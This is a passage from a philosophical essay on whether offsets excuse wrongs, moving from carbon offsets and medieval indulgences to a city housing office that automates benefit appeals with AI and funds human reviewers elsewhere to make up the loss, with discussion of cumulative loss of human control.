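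Byrne (2022), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, suggests a way to condemn Carolina and still excuse the passenger. Byrne distinguishes making someone's death more likely from killing them. Suppose a gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using an eight-chamber revolver with four bullets, so Ben has a one in two chance of dying. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises his chance of dying to four in six. She then steals a bullet, which lowers it back to one in two. If the gunman kills Ben, Byrne thinks Annie has not wronged him, because she left his risk unchanged overall.

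Suppose instead that Annie fires a bullet into the air and stops somebody else from doing the same. If her bullet lands on Ben, she has killed him, and preventing the other shot does not excuse her. Byrne explains the difference by saying that risk is interchangeable, like money in a bank account, so nobody has grounds for complaint once Annie has removed as much risk as she added. A killing can't be cancelled out this way. Byrne treats carbon emissions like the roulette case, because a passenger makes floods more likely without personally flooding anyone's house.

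This defence of carbon offsets has drawbacks. Byrne thinks that a boater whose toxin poisons someone has wronged that person, whether or not the boater also ran an extractor, so Meg may be guilty after all. Byrne also has no general account of the difference between killing people and making their deaths more likely, and finds it hard to classify a thief who steals a cyclist's helmet before a fatal crash. John and colleagues would probably say that the flight itself does harm, because they think people can do harm by long and unpredictable routes.

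Carolina's case shows that leaving everyone's prospect unchanged is not enough to make an act right, though it may still be necessary. An offset that leaves identifiable people with a worse prospect fails even this test, which its defenders prefer.

### Four hours of life

Real carbon offsets may fail that test because a flight releases its carbon at once, while trees take decades to absorb it. In the meantime, the air contains more carbon than if the passenger had stayed at home. People who live during that period face extra risk, and any reduction in risk benefits people who live later. The passenger's case therefore looks like Greg's, with two time periods instead of two rivers.

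Barry and Cullity concede this but argue that the extra risk is tiny. They start from an estimate by Broome, who put the expected harm from one person's lifetime emissions, without offsets, at about six months of life in total, spread over everyone affected. The estimate assumes that the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. Now suppose that the person emits for 75 years and that each year's offsets take effect one year late. Each year's emissions then do harm for one year instead of 1,000, so the harm falls to a thousandth:

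harm that remains = harm without offsets × (lag ÷ time the gas stays in the air)

A thousandth of six months is a little over four hours. For comparison, Barry and Cullity calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States carries an expected loss of 80 hours of life among pedestrians under 20 alone. Since most people think convenience can justify driving, Barry and Cullity suggest it could also justify a loss of four hours.

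The sum treats the harm as equal in every year that the gas remains, and its result depends heavily on the lag. If a tree absorbed carbon evenly over a century, the average lag would be 50 years. Broome's estimate has also varied. Stefánsson cites a later one, which ranges from six months to seven years for an average American. Putting these numbers into the same formula gives:

| Average lag | If lifetime emissions cost six months of life | If they cost seven years |
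|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 hours | 61 hours |
| 50 years | 9 days | 128 days |

With a lag of 50 years, even the lower estimate leaves more harm than the 80 hours from driving, although the 80-hour figure omits most of the people whom drivers kill. The lag is negligible for a machine that captures carbon within a year, but it may not be for a newly planted tree.

Elson admits that his defence fails if people living earlier face more risk. But he doubts that they do, because one passenger's choices rarely change whether a plane flies or a tree gets planted. Buying a ticket helps to keep a route open and buying an offset helps to keep a planting scheme in business, and both effects take time. Mintz-Woo replies that airlines adjust prices almost immediately when demand changes, whereas trees absorb carbon over decades or centuries. Elson answers that an airline may respond to weak demand with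 a sale instead of cancelling flights. That makes it less certain that staying at home reduces emissions, but the trees still absorb carbon just as slowly, so Mintz-Woo's argument is stronger. *Carbon Offsetting* goes further and argues that emitting and offsetting never has the same net result as not emitting.

### Two rivers at the housing office

The main obstacle to applying these arguments to the housing office is that human control belongs to particular people and concerns particular decisions. Adding some in one place does not automatically give any to people elsewhere, whereas removing a tonne of carbon dioxide anywhere lowers the risk for people everywhere, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere.

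If the office funds human reviewers in another city, it doesn't offset the loss to its own claimants, just as running an extractor in one river doesn't protect people exposed to pollution in another. In one respect the office has done worse than Greg, because he only made people more likely to fall ill, whereas the office's claimants are certain to lose their officer.

The other defences of carbon offsets don't help either. Elson's defence depends on nobody knowing who will be harmed, but the office has a list of their names. It also depends on there being no default distribution of harm, but here there is an obvious default, because officers already hear these appeals. Byrne excuses people who only make a harm more likely, but the office itself takes the hearing away. People who disagree about carbon offsets could therefore agree that this offset does not remove the wrong to the claimants.

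The two cities could use a lottery to create the mixing that does not happen naturally. Suppose the other city automated its own 10,000 appeals years ago, and the housing office now pays for enough reviewers to hear 10,000 cases. If the cities put all 20,000 claimants into one lottery for those hearings, everyone has a one in two chance of a human decision. Even though the chances are now equal, the housing office's claimants, who were certain of a human decision before, still lose so that the other city's claimants, who had no chance of one, can gain.

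An offset within a single city comes closer to working. Suppose the city automates benefit appeals but adds the same number of human hearings for parents appealing a school place refusal. Residents who don't know which kind of appeal they might need could see this as an even trade, but someone already waiting on a benefit appeal could not.

Each loss of human control adds to a shared risk of permanent disempowerment, which could affect everyone. Funding an equally effective reviewer elsewhere could therefore return everyone's risk to its earlier level, even if nobody knows exactly how disempowerment would happen. This requires only that the evidence gives no reason to think any one population now faces more danger than before. That condition is harder to meet across borders, because an official who can refuse to apply an unjust rule mainly protects people who live under that official's government.

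Barry and Cullity's rule that help someone already owes cannot count as an offset also applies here. English local authorities already owe homeless applicants the kind of review that Bains describes, so paying for one could not offset automating something else.

### Paying another city not to automate

Suppose the housing office pays a second city to keep its officers and then automates its own appeals. The payment does not reduce the local loss, but it might seem to cancel the pooled loss. If each city hears 10,000 appeals, 10,000 human decisions disappear whether the second city automates or the first city pays it not to and automates instead.

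The second city is in Ned's position, so Barry and Cullity's rule rejects the payment. They would compare the result with a world in which neither city automates, and compared with that world, 10,000 human decisions have been lost. Stefánsson's test leans towards allowing the payment, because his one exception, the driver who pays a neighbour to stay at home, is also a forestalling offset. The payment might pass his test if the pooled loss threatens the same people whichever city automates.

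One could defend the payment by saying that the second city, unlike Ned, would have done nothing wrong by automating. This defence works only if the two cities differ in some relevant way, for example if the second city cannot recruit enough officers and the first one can. Otherwise, if the second city may automate without an offset, the housing office doesn't need one either. If automating without an offset is wrong, the office is using another city's wrongful plan to excuse its own.

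Berkey's rule would allow the payment as part of a larger package. Suppose restoring 10,000 human decisions elsewhere would cost £1 million, and the second city would cancel its plan to automate for £400,000. The office would have to spend the full £1 million, but it could spend £400,000 on the payment and £600,000 on reviewers. The net loss would then be 4,000 human decisions, compared with 10,000 if it spent everything on reviewers and the second city automated. If nobody could restore human decisions at any price, the payment alone would not justify the delegation.

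### When lost control leads to more lost control

The time-lag calculation is less reassuring for delegation than for carbon. Barry and Cullity get their figure of four hours by dividing a one-year lag by the 1,000 years that the gas would otherwise stay in the air. If the housing office would have gone back to human officers after ten years anyway, an offset that arrives a year late leaves a tenth of the loss in place, compared with a thousandth for carbon.

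The sum also assumes that the harm from each tonne does not grow before the offset takes effect. But losses of human influence can cause further losses, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Suppose a delegation removes 100 units of control, and the total loss then grows by 10% a year. (The figures are invented, since nobody has measured this.) After five years, 161 units are missing. If the office then restores the 100 units it first removed, 61 are still missing. After another five years, that gap grows to about 98 units, almost as large as the original loss.

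There may also be a point after which nothing can restore control. *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticizes the scenario, describes the drift in it as an "effectively irreversible process". If society passed that point while the office was still setting up its offset, the offset would achieve nothing. A single delegation is very unlikely to push society past that point, but the harm would be permanent and fall on everyone, so even a short delay carries some expected loss.

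The office could avoid most of the lag by having the reviewers at work before it removes its own officers, just as Meg switches on her extractor when she sets out. It could not rely on reviewers it no longer funds. Byrne's example shows why. Two gunmen plan to play Russian roulette with Ben on the same day, each with four bullets and eight chambers. Annie steals two bullets from the first gunman, who fires and misses. Later she swaps the second gunman's revolver for one with six chambers, and he kills Ben. Ben's overall chance of dying that day was three in four, the same as if Annie had done nothing. Byrne still thinks she wronged him by swapping the revolver, and by then the bullets she had stolen earlier could no longer protect him.

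## Which wrongs could be offset, and why not do more good instead

Carolina left no one's prospects worse but still acted wrongly. A defender of offsets could reply that shooting at a crowd is too serious for any offset to excuse, whereas a flight or a modest delegation is not. John and colleagues object that if an offset can excuse one small wrong, it's hard to explain why a large enough offset couldn't excuse murder.

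Their argument applies to on-target offsets, which spare other people the kind of harm that the offsetter caused, but not to prevention or compensation. At the housing office, it applies to paying for reviewers in another city, but not to giving the office's own claimants a human appeal.

### Five conditions that cannot all be true

John and colleagues list five conditions, each of which looks plausible by itself:

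- *Minimal Offsetting*: at least one act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible if the right on-target offset follows it.
- *No Extreme Offsets*: some acts are so wrong that no offset could make them permissible.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if an offset can excuse one wrong, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, can excuse a wrong that is only negligibly worse.
- *Transitivity*: if one wrong is no less serious than a second, and the second is no less serious than a third, then the first is no less serious than the third.
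- *Deontic Density*: whenever one wrong is noticeably worse than another, some possible wrong falls between them.

To see why they conflict, suppose that an offset can excuse some minor wrong, as Minimal Offsetting requires. Deontic Density and Transitivity let us line up wrongs from that one to something as terrible as we like, each only negligibly worse than the one before. Non-Arbitrariness implies that if an offset can excuse one wrong in the line, an offset can also excuse the next, so offsets can excuse even the last. No Extreme Offsets rules that out, so at least one of the five conditions is false.

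(Taken literally, Deontic Density is slightly too weak for this. Always finding a wrong in between doesn't guarantee that a finite number of small steps will get from one end to the other. John and colleagues clearly intend the stronger condition, that the range of wrongs has no large gaps.)

A defender of offsets has to keep Minimal Offsetting and give up something else. Giving up No Extreme Offsets would allow Marvin to burn down the house as long as he donated enough. There is little reason to give up Transitivity. Some philosophers doubt that "better than" is transitive because of puzzling cases, but John and colleagues see no such cases when acts are compared by how seriously wrong they are.

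Giving up Deontic Density is more tempting. Perhaps wrongs fall into separate classes, with killings far above everything else, and offsets can excuse only the wrongs in the lower class. John and colleagues reply that risky acts fall between the two classes. An act might have a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, or two in a thousand, and so on, which places it between giving them a paper cut and murdering them. Unless any chance of killing is as bad as murder, or wrongness jumps at some exact probability, the wrongness of these acts increases without a gap.

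That leaves Non-Arbitrariness. Without it, a $10,000 donation to a workplace safety group might excuse breaking a colleague's arm, while millions of dollars would not excuse breaking it very slightly worse. An arm-breaker who donates would have done nothing wrong on one side of this line, while an almost identical one on the other side would have done something seriously wrong, whatever the donation. One could reply that every moral theory already draws a sharp line between permissible and wrong acts, but crossing that line makes little difference, because an act just beyond it is barely wrong.

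John and colleagues would rather give up Minimal Offsetting. Giving it up implies that everyone who takes a wrongful flight and offsets it has still acted wrongly. They admit that this is hard to accept, but point out that carbon is an unusual case. Few people think that donating to an anti-bullying charity makes it acceptable to punch a colleague. People may also judge carbon offsets leniently because the victims are anonymous, and often poor or not yet born. Passengers may also still have a duty to donate once they have flown, and John and colleagues suspect that people confuse this duty with the idea that donating means they did nothing wrong.

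Another approach sorts wrongs by kind instead of seriousness. In *Axiology, Morality, Law* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander separates acts that merely make the world worse from acts that break the rules people rely on to live together. He would accept a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year if its owner prevented 1.1 million tons elsewhere, but not spitting in a stranger's face and then donating to a fund that prevents spitting, even though spitting does far less harm.

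Alexander calls the idea "sort of hand-wavy", and it doesn't refute John and colleagues. He thinks the power plant breaks no moral rule, so there is no wrong for its offset to excuse. He disagrees with them mainly about whether emitting carbon is wrong, and agrees that an offset of matching size does not excuse a real wrong. His distinction would separate the two parts of the housing office's loss. The pooled loss makes the world a little worse, which an offset could balance. But claimants who had been promised a hearing could say that the office broke a rule they relied on.

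### From the mailroom to the election

John and colleagues' proof is easy to adapt to delegation, which they don't discuss. Suppose the city gives AI systems increasingly important jobs. The systems first sort the housing office's mail, then recommend decisions on benefit appeals, then decide the appeals, and finally run the city's elections, including ruling on disputed ballots and declaring the winner.

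The proof has to start with the first delegation that would be wrong without an offset. Sorting mail probably wrongs nobody, so it leaves nothing to excuse. Suppose the first wrongful delegation is letting the AI system decide 100 of the 10,000 appeals with no officer involved, and that funding 100 human hearings in another city excuses it. Then funding some slightly larger number of hearings should excuse automating 101 appeals, and so on up to 10,000.

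A different kind of small step, based on John and colleagues' point about risk, leads from appeals to elections. The city could automate all the appeals and also accept a one in a thousand chance that an AI system will run the next election. Then it could accept two in a thousand, and so on until the handover is certain. If automating the first 100 appeals was excusable, Non-Arbitrariness implies that some offset would excuse handing over the election too. Anyone who finds that absurd must either deny that the hearings elsewhere excused automating the first 100 appeals or say where the series should stop.

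Irreversibility may be the best candidate for a stopping point. A city that regrets automating its appeals can hire officers again, and voters can elect a council that promises to do so, but a city that hands over its elections may lose the means of undoing that delegation or any other. This is a difference in kind, and it fits Sienicki and Sienicki's account of permanent disempowerment. It also matters for offsets in particular, because a city whose offset fails can go back to the old arrangement only if the delegation is reversible.

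But reversibility comes in degrees. Going back to human officers might take a month if they still work in the building, or ten years if nobody has trained a new one since. If the limit is five years, a delegation that would take five years and a day to reverse can't be offset. The city could instead refuse to offset only delegations that nobody could ever undo, but it won't know in advance which ones they are. It would have to rule out an offset either at any chance of irreversibility or at some exact percentage. If any chance is enough, no delegation that carries a pooled loss could be offset, because the pooled loss is itself a small addition to the risk of permanent disempowerment.

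Irreversibility is also different from seriousness. Shredding the mailroom's old address cards is irreversible but trivial, while letting an AI system run one election is serious even if the city could hold that election again later.

So irreversibility is a good reason to treat elections differently from mail, but it doesn't show why two nearly identical delegations should fall on opposite sides of a line. The city might still adopt an exact limit as a policy, much as the law sets a minimum age for buying alcohol, while accepting that nothing morally important happens at the limit. That could be sensible, but the proof would still apply, because it is about what is right or wrong, not which rules are convenient.

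In *Moral Indulgences*, Chan and Crummett (2019) think it can be permissible to pollute more than one's fair share and then buy a large carbon offset, but not to murder one person and save two others to make up for it. They explain the difference by arguing that an offset works only if everybody could follow the principle behind it.

Some offsets for delegation would do badly on this test. If every city automated its appeals and paid another city not to, there would be no city left to pay. If every city automated its appeals and funded enough human reviewers elsewhere to hear the same number of cases, every claimant would get a human reviewer from somewhere else, which would defeat the purpose of automating. Carbon offsets are different because everyone could in principle remove as much carbon as they emit.

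### What else the money could buy

Stefánsson argues that even after someone has decided to fly, or a city has decided to automate, they usually have a stronger reason to spend the money on something other than the matching offset.

He starts with the roughly 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas that an average American emits over a lifetime. At $5 a tonne, William MacAskill's figure for a very cheap charity, offsetting it all costs $6,000. On Broome's estimates, that saves between six months and seven years of life in total. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Malaria Consortium saves a life for $3,000 to $5,000. Most of the people saved are young children who can expect to live more than 57 further years.

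| How to spend $6,000 | Expected years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Offset a lifetime's emissions | 0.5 to 7 |
| Give to the malaria charity | about 68 to 114 |

The malaria donation does roughly ten times as much good, even if the offset does as much as Broome thinks possible. Most buyers pay closer to $15 a tonne for offsets, which makes the comparison less favorable to offsetting. Stefánsson is comparing what one person can achieve, and doesn't claim that the world would be better if everybody gave to malaria charities and nobody offset.

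Broome had considered this objection and rejected it because he thought that people who do not offset act unjustly, and that doing more good elsewhere does not normally justify an injustice. Stefánsson's answer depends on his argument that offsets protect different people from those the emissions harm. If the offset does not give the victims what the passenger owes them, it is mostly an inefficient way of doing good.

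Stefánsson thinks the common feeling that polluters should clean up their pollution, because whoever breaks something should fix it, is misplaced. If I break Abel's window, I should mend it because it belongs to Abel, but nobody owes the atmosphere anything. The emissions might damage Carlita's house or injure her, and the offset would repair neither harm. He allows that a passenger may have some weak duty to prevent the same kind of harm, but thinks the much greater good of the malaria donation outweighs it. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* argues instead that even partly fulfilling such duties can give the passenger a stronger reason to offset than to help strangers more efficiently.

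In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey goes further than Stefánsson and suggests that doing more good can be the better choice even when the offset would benefit the people who were put at risk. In Berkey's example, Jennifer's car gives off a mildly carcinogenic gas that doesn't travel far. She takes five pleasure drives through a wealthy neighbourhood, which raises each resident's risk of cancer by about a hundredth of one percent. For $1,000 she could remove the gas she added. She could instead remove the same amount from a poor neighbourhood where exposure and cancer rates are 25 times as high, or give the money to a malaria charity.

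Berkey thinks Jennifer wronged the wealthy residents and probably owes them an apology, but should spend the $1,000 elsewhere. The residents were unjustly well off before she drove past and still are, which weakens their claim to the money.

This argument would not help the housing office. People who appeal housing benefit decisions are rarely among the unjustly advantaged in their city. The human appeal and the payments also both go to the claimants, so Stefánsson's reason for preferring malaria doesn't apply to either. It does apply to reviewers in another city if the office means them to make up for the local loss. If the reviewers are instead meant to offset the pooled loss, they might protect the same people whom the delegation endangers. The office would then have to compare a tiny reduction in the risk of permanent disempowerment with a child's life, and nobody has measured that reduction.

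### The donation was possible anyway

Stefánsson's argument might suggest that a person who cares only about consequences could fly and give to a malaria charity with a clear conscience. Most consequentialist theories do not allow this, as an example from Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, helps to show. Eating a steak causes 10 units of expected harm to future cows, because it encourages farmers to raise more of them. A $50 donation to an effective animal charity creates 50 units of expected wellbeing. The overall results, leaving aside the diner's own pleasure, are:

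| | No donation | $50 donation |
|---|---|---|
| No steak | 0 | +50 |
| Steak | −10 | +40 |

Eating the steak and donating is better than merely skipping the steak, which explains the appeal of offsetting. But the diner could skip the steak and donate as well. On maximising consequentialism, an act is permissible only if it leads to the best available result, so the diner must do exactly that. The steak makes things 10 units worse whether or not the diner donates. (As Askell notes, people who skip the steak and keep their $50 also act wrongly on this theory.)

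The verdict changes if we judge an act by what the person will in fact do afterwards, a view philosophers call actualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) introduces the dispute over this view with an invitation to your ex-partner's wedding. It would be best to accept and be pleasant, but you know that if you go, you will freely choose to get drunk and ruin the day. Actualists think you should decline, while possibilists think you should accept because you could go and behave well.

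An actualist would ask what the diner will actually do. If the diner would skip the steak and spend the $50 on new sneakers, the choice is between 0 for skipping the steak and +40 for eating it and donating. Eating the steak comes out ahead, but only because the diner is unwilling to donate otherwise. Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, confirms that actualist consequentialism permits offsets on these terms, and mentions that some philosophers treat consequences like this as a reason to reject actualism.

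Askell finds actualism more plausible than its rival but is troubled that the same argument could justify torture if the donation were big enough. She replies that accepting such trades would damage valuable social norms, and that people who make them tend to become worse. But she admits that these replies depend on how the world happens to be. John and colleagues add that actualism rarely helps real passengers, because most of them could easily donate without booking a flight.

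Delegation may be an exception, because automating often saves money. Suppose the housing office saves £2 million a year in salaries and spends £1 million of that on reviewers elsewhere. If it kept its officers, it might have no money for the reviewers. John and colleagues briefly consider people who can afford to offset only because of the harmful act, such as someone who earns a great deal on a business trip. They think such cases are uncommon and doubt that these count as offsetting, since the person is choosing the lesser evil.

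Foerster's definition supports the same conclusion, because it requires that the person could have done the good act without the bad one. So if the savings are the only source of money, the office should defend its plan as the best use of a limited budget. That defence raises Stefánsson's question of why the £1 million should go to reviewers, and it fails if the city could have raised the money another way.

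Satisficing consequentialism is less demanding, since an act only has to do enough good. Foerster finds that offsets can succeed if this standard applies to the good a person does over a whole life, but not if it applies to each act separately. John and colleagues object to any fixed standard of "enough", because in a world well above the standard, someone could commit arson and still meet it.

Under rule consequentialism, people should follow the rules that would have the best results. Foerster thinks that if everyone obeyed the rules perfectly, the best rules would require people to avoid the harm and donate anyway. Real people might be more willing to follow a rule that lets them offset, so it could do more good. Elson suggests a rule of this kind, requiring people to repair the expected damage they do in chaotic situations.

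### Choosing a less harmful pleasure

Stefánsson takes the emissions as given. Barry and Cullity reply that someone planning a trip for fun has three options:

- go, and pay for offsets
- go, and use the same money to do more good
- have fun in some way that emits less, and use the money saved to do good

They think it's hard to justify indulging in a harmful pleasure and donating to charity when the person could have indulged and offset the harm. If you can do something without seriously endangering others, you can't normally justify doing it dangerously by saying that you gave the money you saved to a good cause. This is convincing as long as the offset really does remove the risk. But the person who offsets must still explain why they didn't choose a less harmful pleasure and give the money away.

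The housing office faces a similar choice. It could automate the appeal decisions and fund reviewers, automate them and fund malaria treatment, or have the AI system prepare the files while officers keep deciding the appeals. If preparing the files this way achieves most of the savings, the office will struggle to justify removing the officers. If officers are so scarce that claimants would otherwise wait a year, the office has a better case than the holidaymaker, because claimants have much more at stake than enjoyment.

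### Why avoiding the harm is still better

The average American could offset a year's emissions for about $210. In *Carbon Offsetting*, the philosopher Dan Baras asks whether someone who pays that sum is in the same moral position as someone who emits nothing. The argument that the two are morally equivalent assumes that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and that the net result is what matters. Baras rejects both premises.

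Baras considers the failures of the factual premise more important. Coal and oil left in the ground would have kept their carbon out of the air for another 100 to 200 million years on average, whereas trees rot and release most of theirs within a century or so. Even if the warming from a flight lasts only thousands of years, it outlasts the trees. Emissions calculators also tend to leave out indirect effects, such as the building of airports and the example that a passenger sets, which worries Baras as an ethics professor who flies. And because offsets usually take effect late, relying on them speeds up climate change and leaves people less time to adapt. Buying extra offsets could in principle make up for all of this, but it's difficult to know how many to buy.

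Baras argues against the moral premise with the example of a reservoir that many people are secretly poisoning. You can add some toxin and then take the same amount out, or add none. The water ends up equally dangerous, but he thinks adding none is clearly preferable, because adding toxin and removing it involves you in a harmful scheme. Barry and Cullity's Meg does something very similar. They can agree that what she does may be worse than rowing and still deny that she imposes any risk.

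One objection is that this puts avoiding personal involvement in pollution ahead of reducing pollution. If someone bought enough offsets to make the air much cleaner, it would be odd to tell them to stay at home instead. Baras concedes this when the improvement is large, but says his intuitions are unclear when it is small. So he gives personal involvement some weight, but accepts that the net effect usually matters more.

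He also draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that people may reasonably differ in how much risk they tolerate, so anyone who imposes risks on strangers should be cautious. On this view, an offset that will only probably cancel a flight's emissions is not enough.

Baras rejects the criticism that offsetting is like stealing from one person and preventing a theft from another, because a thief can avoid stealing, whereas nobody can live without changing whom the weather harms. The comparison fits the housing office better than it fits the passenger, because the office can avoid taking hearings away from its claimants by leaving the officers in place.

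Baras concludes that people should offset the emissions they cause, but that avoiding emissions is morally better. He also believes people have a duty to cut their emissions significantly without relying on offsets. His arguments support this stronger claim less directly, because whether someone must give up a flight depends partly on what the flight is worth to them, and he sets that question aside.

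Nobody can avoid emissions that are already in the air. Lukas Tank argues that since past emissions go on doing harm, justice requires people to bring their *lifetime* emissions down to net zero, which for almost everyone means buying offsets. Even then, he thinks, past emitters can't completely stop doing harm. A city that automated its appeals five years ago also has past conduct to make up for, but unlike a passenger, it can undo the delegation by bringing the officers back, although that would come too late for the claimants who lost their appeals without a hearing.

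## Indulgences, licences and who could grant permission

Critics of carbon offsets often call them indulgences, after the remissions that the medieval Catholic Church sold to sinners, because they think offsets let people pay to go on doing wrong. In *Tales of Carbon Offsets*, Dalsgaard finds this comparison too simple. The Church sold indulgences during only part of their history, and even then it did not officially offer permission to go on doing wrong.

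### What an indulgence remitted

In Catholic teaching, forgiveness removes the guilt of a sin but leaves some punishment to serve. The sinner can work this off in life through prayer, penance and good deeds, or serve it after death in purgatory. An indulgence cancels some or all of the remaining punishment. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, limits indulgences to sins "whose guilt has already been forgiven". The Catholic blog post *Carbon Offsets Vs. Indulgences* concludes that an indulgence can't be a licence to go on sinning, because it does nothing for people who haven't repented and so haven't been forgiven.

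Church officials originally granted indulgences without selling them. A pilgrimage, prayers or a gift to the Church might earn one, but nobody could demand one in return. Sales grew out of the Crusades, when popes offered indulgences first to people who took part and later to people who paid. The trade spread from about 1187 until the Council of Trent abolished it in 1562–63. Even during that period, a payment could look like charity. In early fifteenth-century England, for instance, the money might help the poor or maintain a local church.

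According to the activist Kevin Smith, whom Dalsgaard quotes, the Church sold indulgences on the theory that the clergy did more good deeds than their own sins required, and that the surplus could be sold to people with more money than time to repent. Smith thinks offset companies do the same with "good climate deeds". Dalsgaard shares many of Smith's political objections to offsets but points out that repentance has no clear equivalent in the carbon market. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether or not the person responsible feels remorse. Personal guilt can't explain most of the trade either, since companies bought about 81% of voluntary offsets in 2009 and individual consumers only 5%.

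The journalist George Monbiot made the comparison famous in *Selling Indulgences* (2006), which attacked a travel agent that charged £3 to offset a flight to Spain and an oil company that offered to neutralise a year's driving for £20. He compared these offers with a price list from a nineteenth-century history of the Netherlands, in which absolution cost eleven ducats for poisoning and seven livres and three carlines for perjury. According to that history, priests sold pardons even for crimes that the buyer was "about to" commit.

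Advance pardons of that kind are the opposite of what the Catechism describes. They work as licences, and Monbiot fears that offsets will work as licences to pollute. He also had an argument that doesn't depend on the history. By his calculations, rich countries had to cut their emissions by 90% by 2030. Even if every offset were genuine and offsets made every poor country carbon-free, rich countries would still have to cut most of their own emissions.

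The columnist David Roberts called the comparison between carbon offsets and indulgences a smear. He argued, in a passage quoted in Ensia (2013), that if the total amount of sin was what mattered, and indulgences really reduced it, they "would have been a perfectly sensible idea". This is a good reply about carbon totals, but both of its conditions can fail. Offsets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave their buyers legal permission to emit, according to a rejoinder in Grist. If a factory emits 100 extra tonnes because it bought offsets that save only 80, total emissions rise by 20.

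The other condition fails whenever a particular victim has a complaint, as Marvin's victims would. At the housing office, Roberts's reply could therefore apply to the pooled loss but not to the local one.

### Forgiveness, permission and price

Much of the dispute comes from treating four different transactions as if they were the same:

| | When it applies | What it does | Is the act still wrong or forbidden? |
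|---|---|---|---|
| Indulgence | After the sin and its forgiveness | Cancels punishment that remains | Yes |
| Licence | Before the act | Permits something otherwise forbidden | No |
| Fee | Before or after | Pays for something already allowed | No |
| Fine | After the act | Punishes the person who did it | Yes |

Suppose the law forbids cities from deciding appeals without a human officer. An act of the legislature exempting the housing office would be a licence. If the legislature let any city automate appeals but charged £20 a case, the £20 would be a fee. If it kept the ban and charged £20 for each breach, the £20 would be a fine. An office that budgeted for that fine every year would be treating it as a fee.

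The closest thing to an indulgence would be a payment a city made after admitting that it was wrong to automate without permission and bringing back its officers. It might fund extra hearings, for example, to make up for the claimants it had already failed. Few people would call that paying to do wrong. The payment would look very different if the city made it in advance and planned to keep the AI system.

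An offset differs from all four because it only has to produce a good effect, and whoever provides it doesn't need the authority to permit the act. For example, a charity can plant trees to offset a flight without being able to give anyone permission to fly.

### Goodin's objections

The philosopher Robert Goodin worked out the comparison more fully in *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994). He begins with the economist's explanation of pollution, which is that nobody owns clean air or the climate, so polluters pay nothing for using them up and there is nobody "you could pay for permission". Economists usually recommend that governments charge for pollution. Goodin argues that such charges amount to selling rights to destroy nature, much as the Church sold God's grace. *Market Based Solutions* (Beder, 1996) summarises his objections from an earlier version of the paper.

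Goodin's best-known objection is that governments have no right to sell permission to destroy a natural world they don't own, just as the Church had no right to sell forgiveness that was God's to give. People who think nature has its own integrity can object that the sale violates it, and those who think of humans as nature's stewards can object that the government is a bad steward. Dirix et al. (2016) set out a similar argument that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions is a common good, which neither polluters nor regulators may sell.

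In a reply that Heutel and Kelleher discuss, Simon Caney and Cameron Hepburn argue that a pollution permit need not transfer ownership of anything. The global community could grant a right to *use* the atmosphere, as a council can let people hold a picnic in a park without selling them the park. This answers the objection about ownership, but it doesn't show that any existing government may act for the global community, and a right to use something doesn't obviously include a right to use it up.

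Goodin also objects that some things shouldn't be for sale even if somebody owns them. There may be good reasons to allow pollution, but he denies that profit is one of them and doesn't want permission to go to the highest bidder. People may reasonably resent having their surroundings depend on how rich somebody else is. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* rejects the claim that such sales unfairly favour the rich. Heutel and Kelleher think that whether they do depends on how fairly a society distributes income, the burdens of pollution and the revenue from the charge.

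Payment can also make a wrong look right. Someone who pays a pollution charge seems to have official approval, and continuing permission year after year strengthens that impression. Goodin distinguishes between pollution that is "merely all right" and pollution that is "actually right". A government that uses a tax to keep pollution below a safe limit can treat what remains as a regrettable compromise, but if it sets the tax to produce the economically optimal amount, it implies that society should want this amount.

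Goodin next criticizes indulging some people but not everyone. Pollution charges often assume that the environment can absorb the waste of a few polluters but not of everybody, so the charge determines who gets to pollute. Goodin objects that this treats nature's tolerance as a quota to fill, with "just as many renegades as nature itself will tolerate". The same reasoning would be riskier for delegation, because nobody knows how many human decisions a society can hand to AI systems before people lose control of it.

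His last objection concerns who receives the money. If pollution wrongs nature, paying people can't put that right. Paying them makes more sense if pollution wrongs people, but money may still be a poor substitute for what they have lost. It may likewise be a poor substitute for the hearing that the housing office's claimants lost.

These objections fit taxes and permits better than they fit voluntary offsets. An offset company has every right to sell tree planting or cookstoves. The ownership objection applies only if someone claims that buying them also brings permission to do the harm. In practice, the buyer makes that claim, so the person who wants to do the harm also declares it permissible. The housing office would do the same if it chose its own offset and then declared that it justified automating.

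Michael Sandel similarly worries that buying permits amounts to "the outsourcing of an obligation". Heutel and Kelleher compare this to the American Civil War, when men could pay to avoid military service. Spiekermann (2014), in *Buying Low, Flying High*, finds the comparison with conscription weak, because a paid substitute risks injury and death, whereas someone who sells an emissions reduction usually takes no special risk and may benefit in other ways. Human reviewers take no such risk either. But some obligations are hard to outsource even when the work is safe, because they are owed to particular people. The office can hire someone else to conduct the hearings it owes its claimants, but it can't discharge that duty by giving hearings to other people.

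### When other people don't do their share

Spiekermann was offered a £2.31 carbon offset for a flight from London to Hamburg. In 2010, voluntary offsets covered about 131 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than half of one percent of global emissions of around 30 billion tonnes. Because so little is offset, buyers can choose the cheapest projects. If everybody had to offset their excess emissions, the cheap projects would run out and the price would rise.

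So is it enough to buy a cheap offset? Berkey thought that buyers should spend what removing the carbon would cost if everyone offset. Spiekermann disagrees, and uses a lake to explain why. Four neighbours take more fish than the lake can replace, which will ruin the people who fish there in a hundred years. Each could make up for their own catch by buying one unit of breeding measures, such as planting reeds. The price of a unit depends on how many units the neighbours buy altogether:

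| Units bought | Price of each unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | £100 |
| 2 | £200 |
| 3 | £300 |
| 4 | £400 |

You buy one unit, and the other three buy nothing. Spiekermann compares three views of what you owe:

- You should go on buying measures as long as they do more good than the money would do you.
- You should sacrifice as much as you would if everyone did their share. That is £400, enough to buy two units at £200 each.
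- You should cancel the effect of your own fishing, which costs £100.

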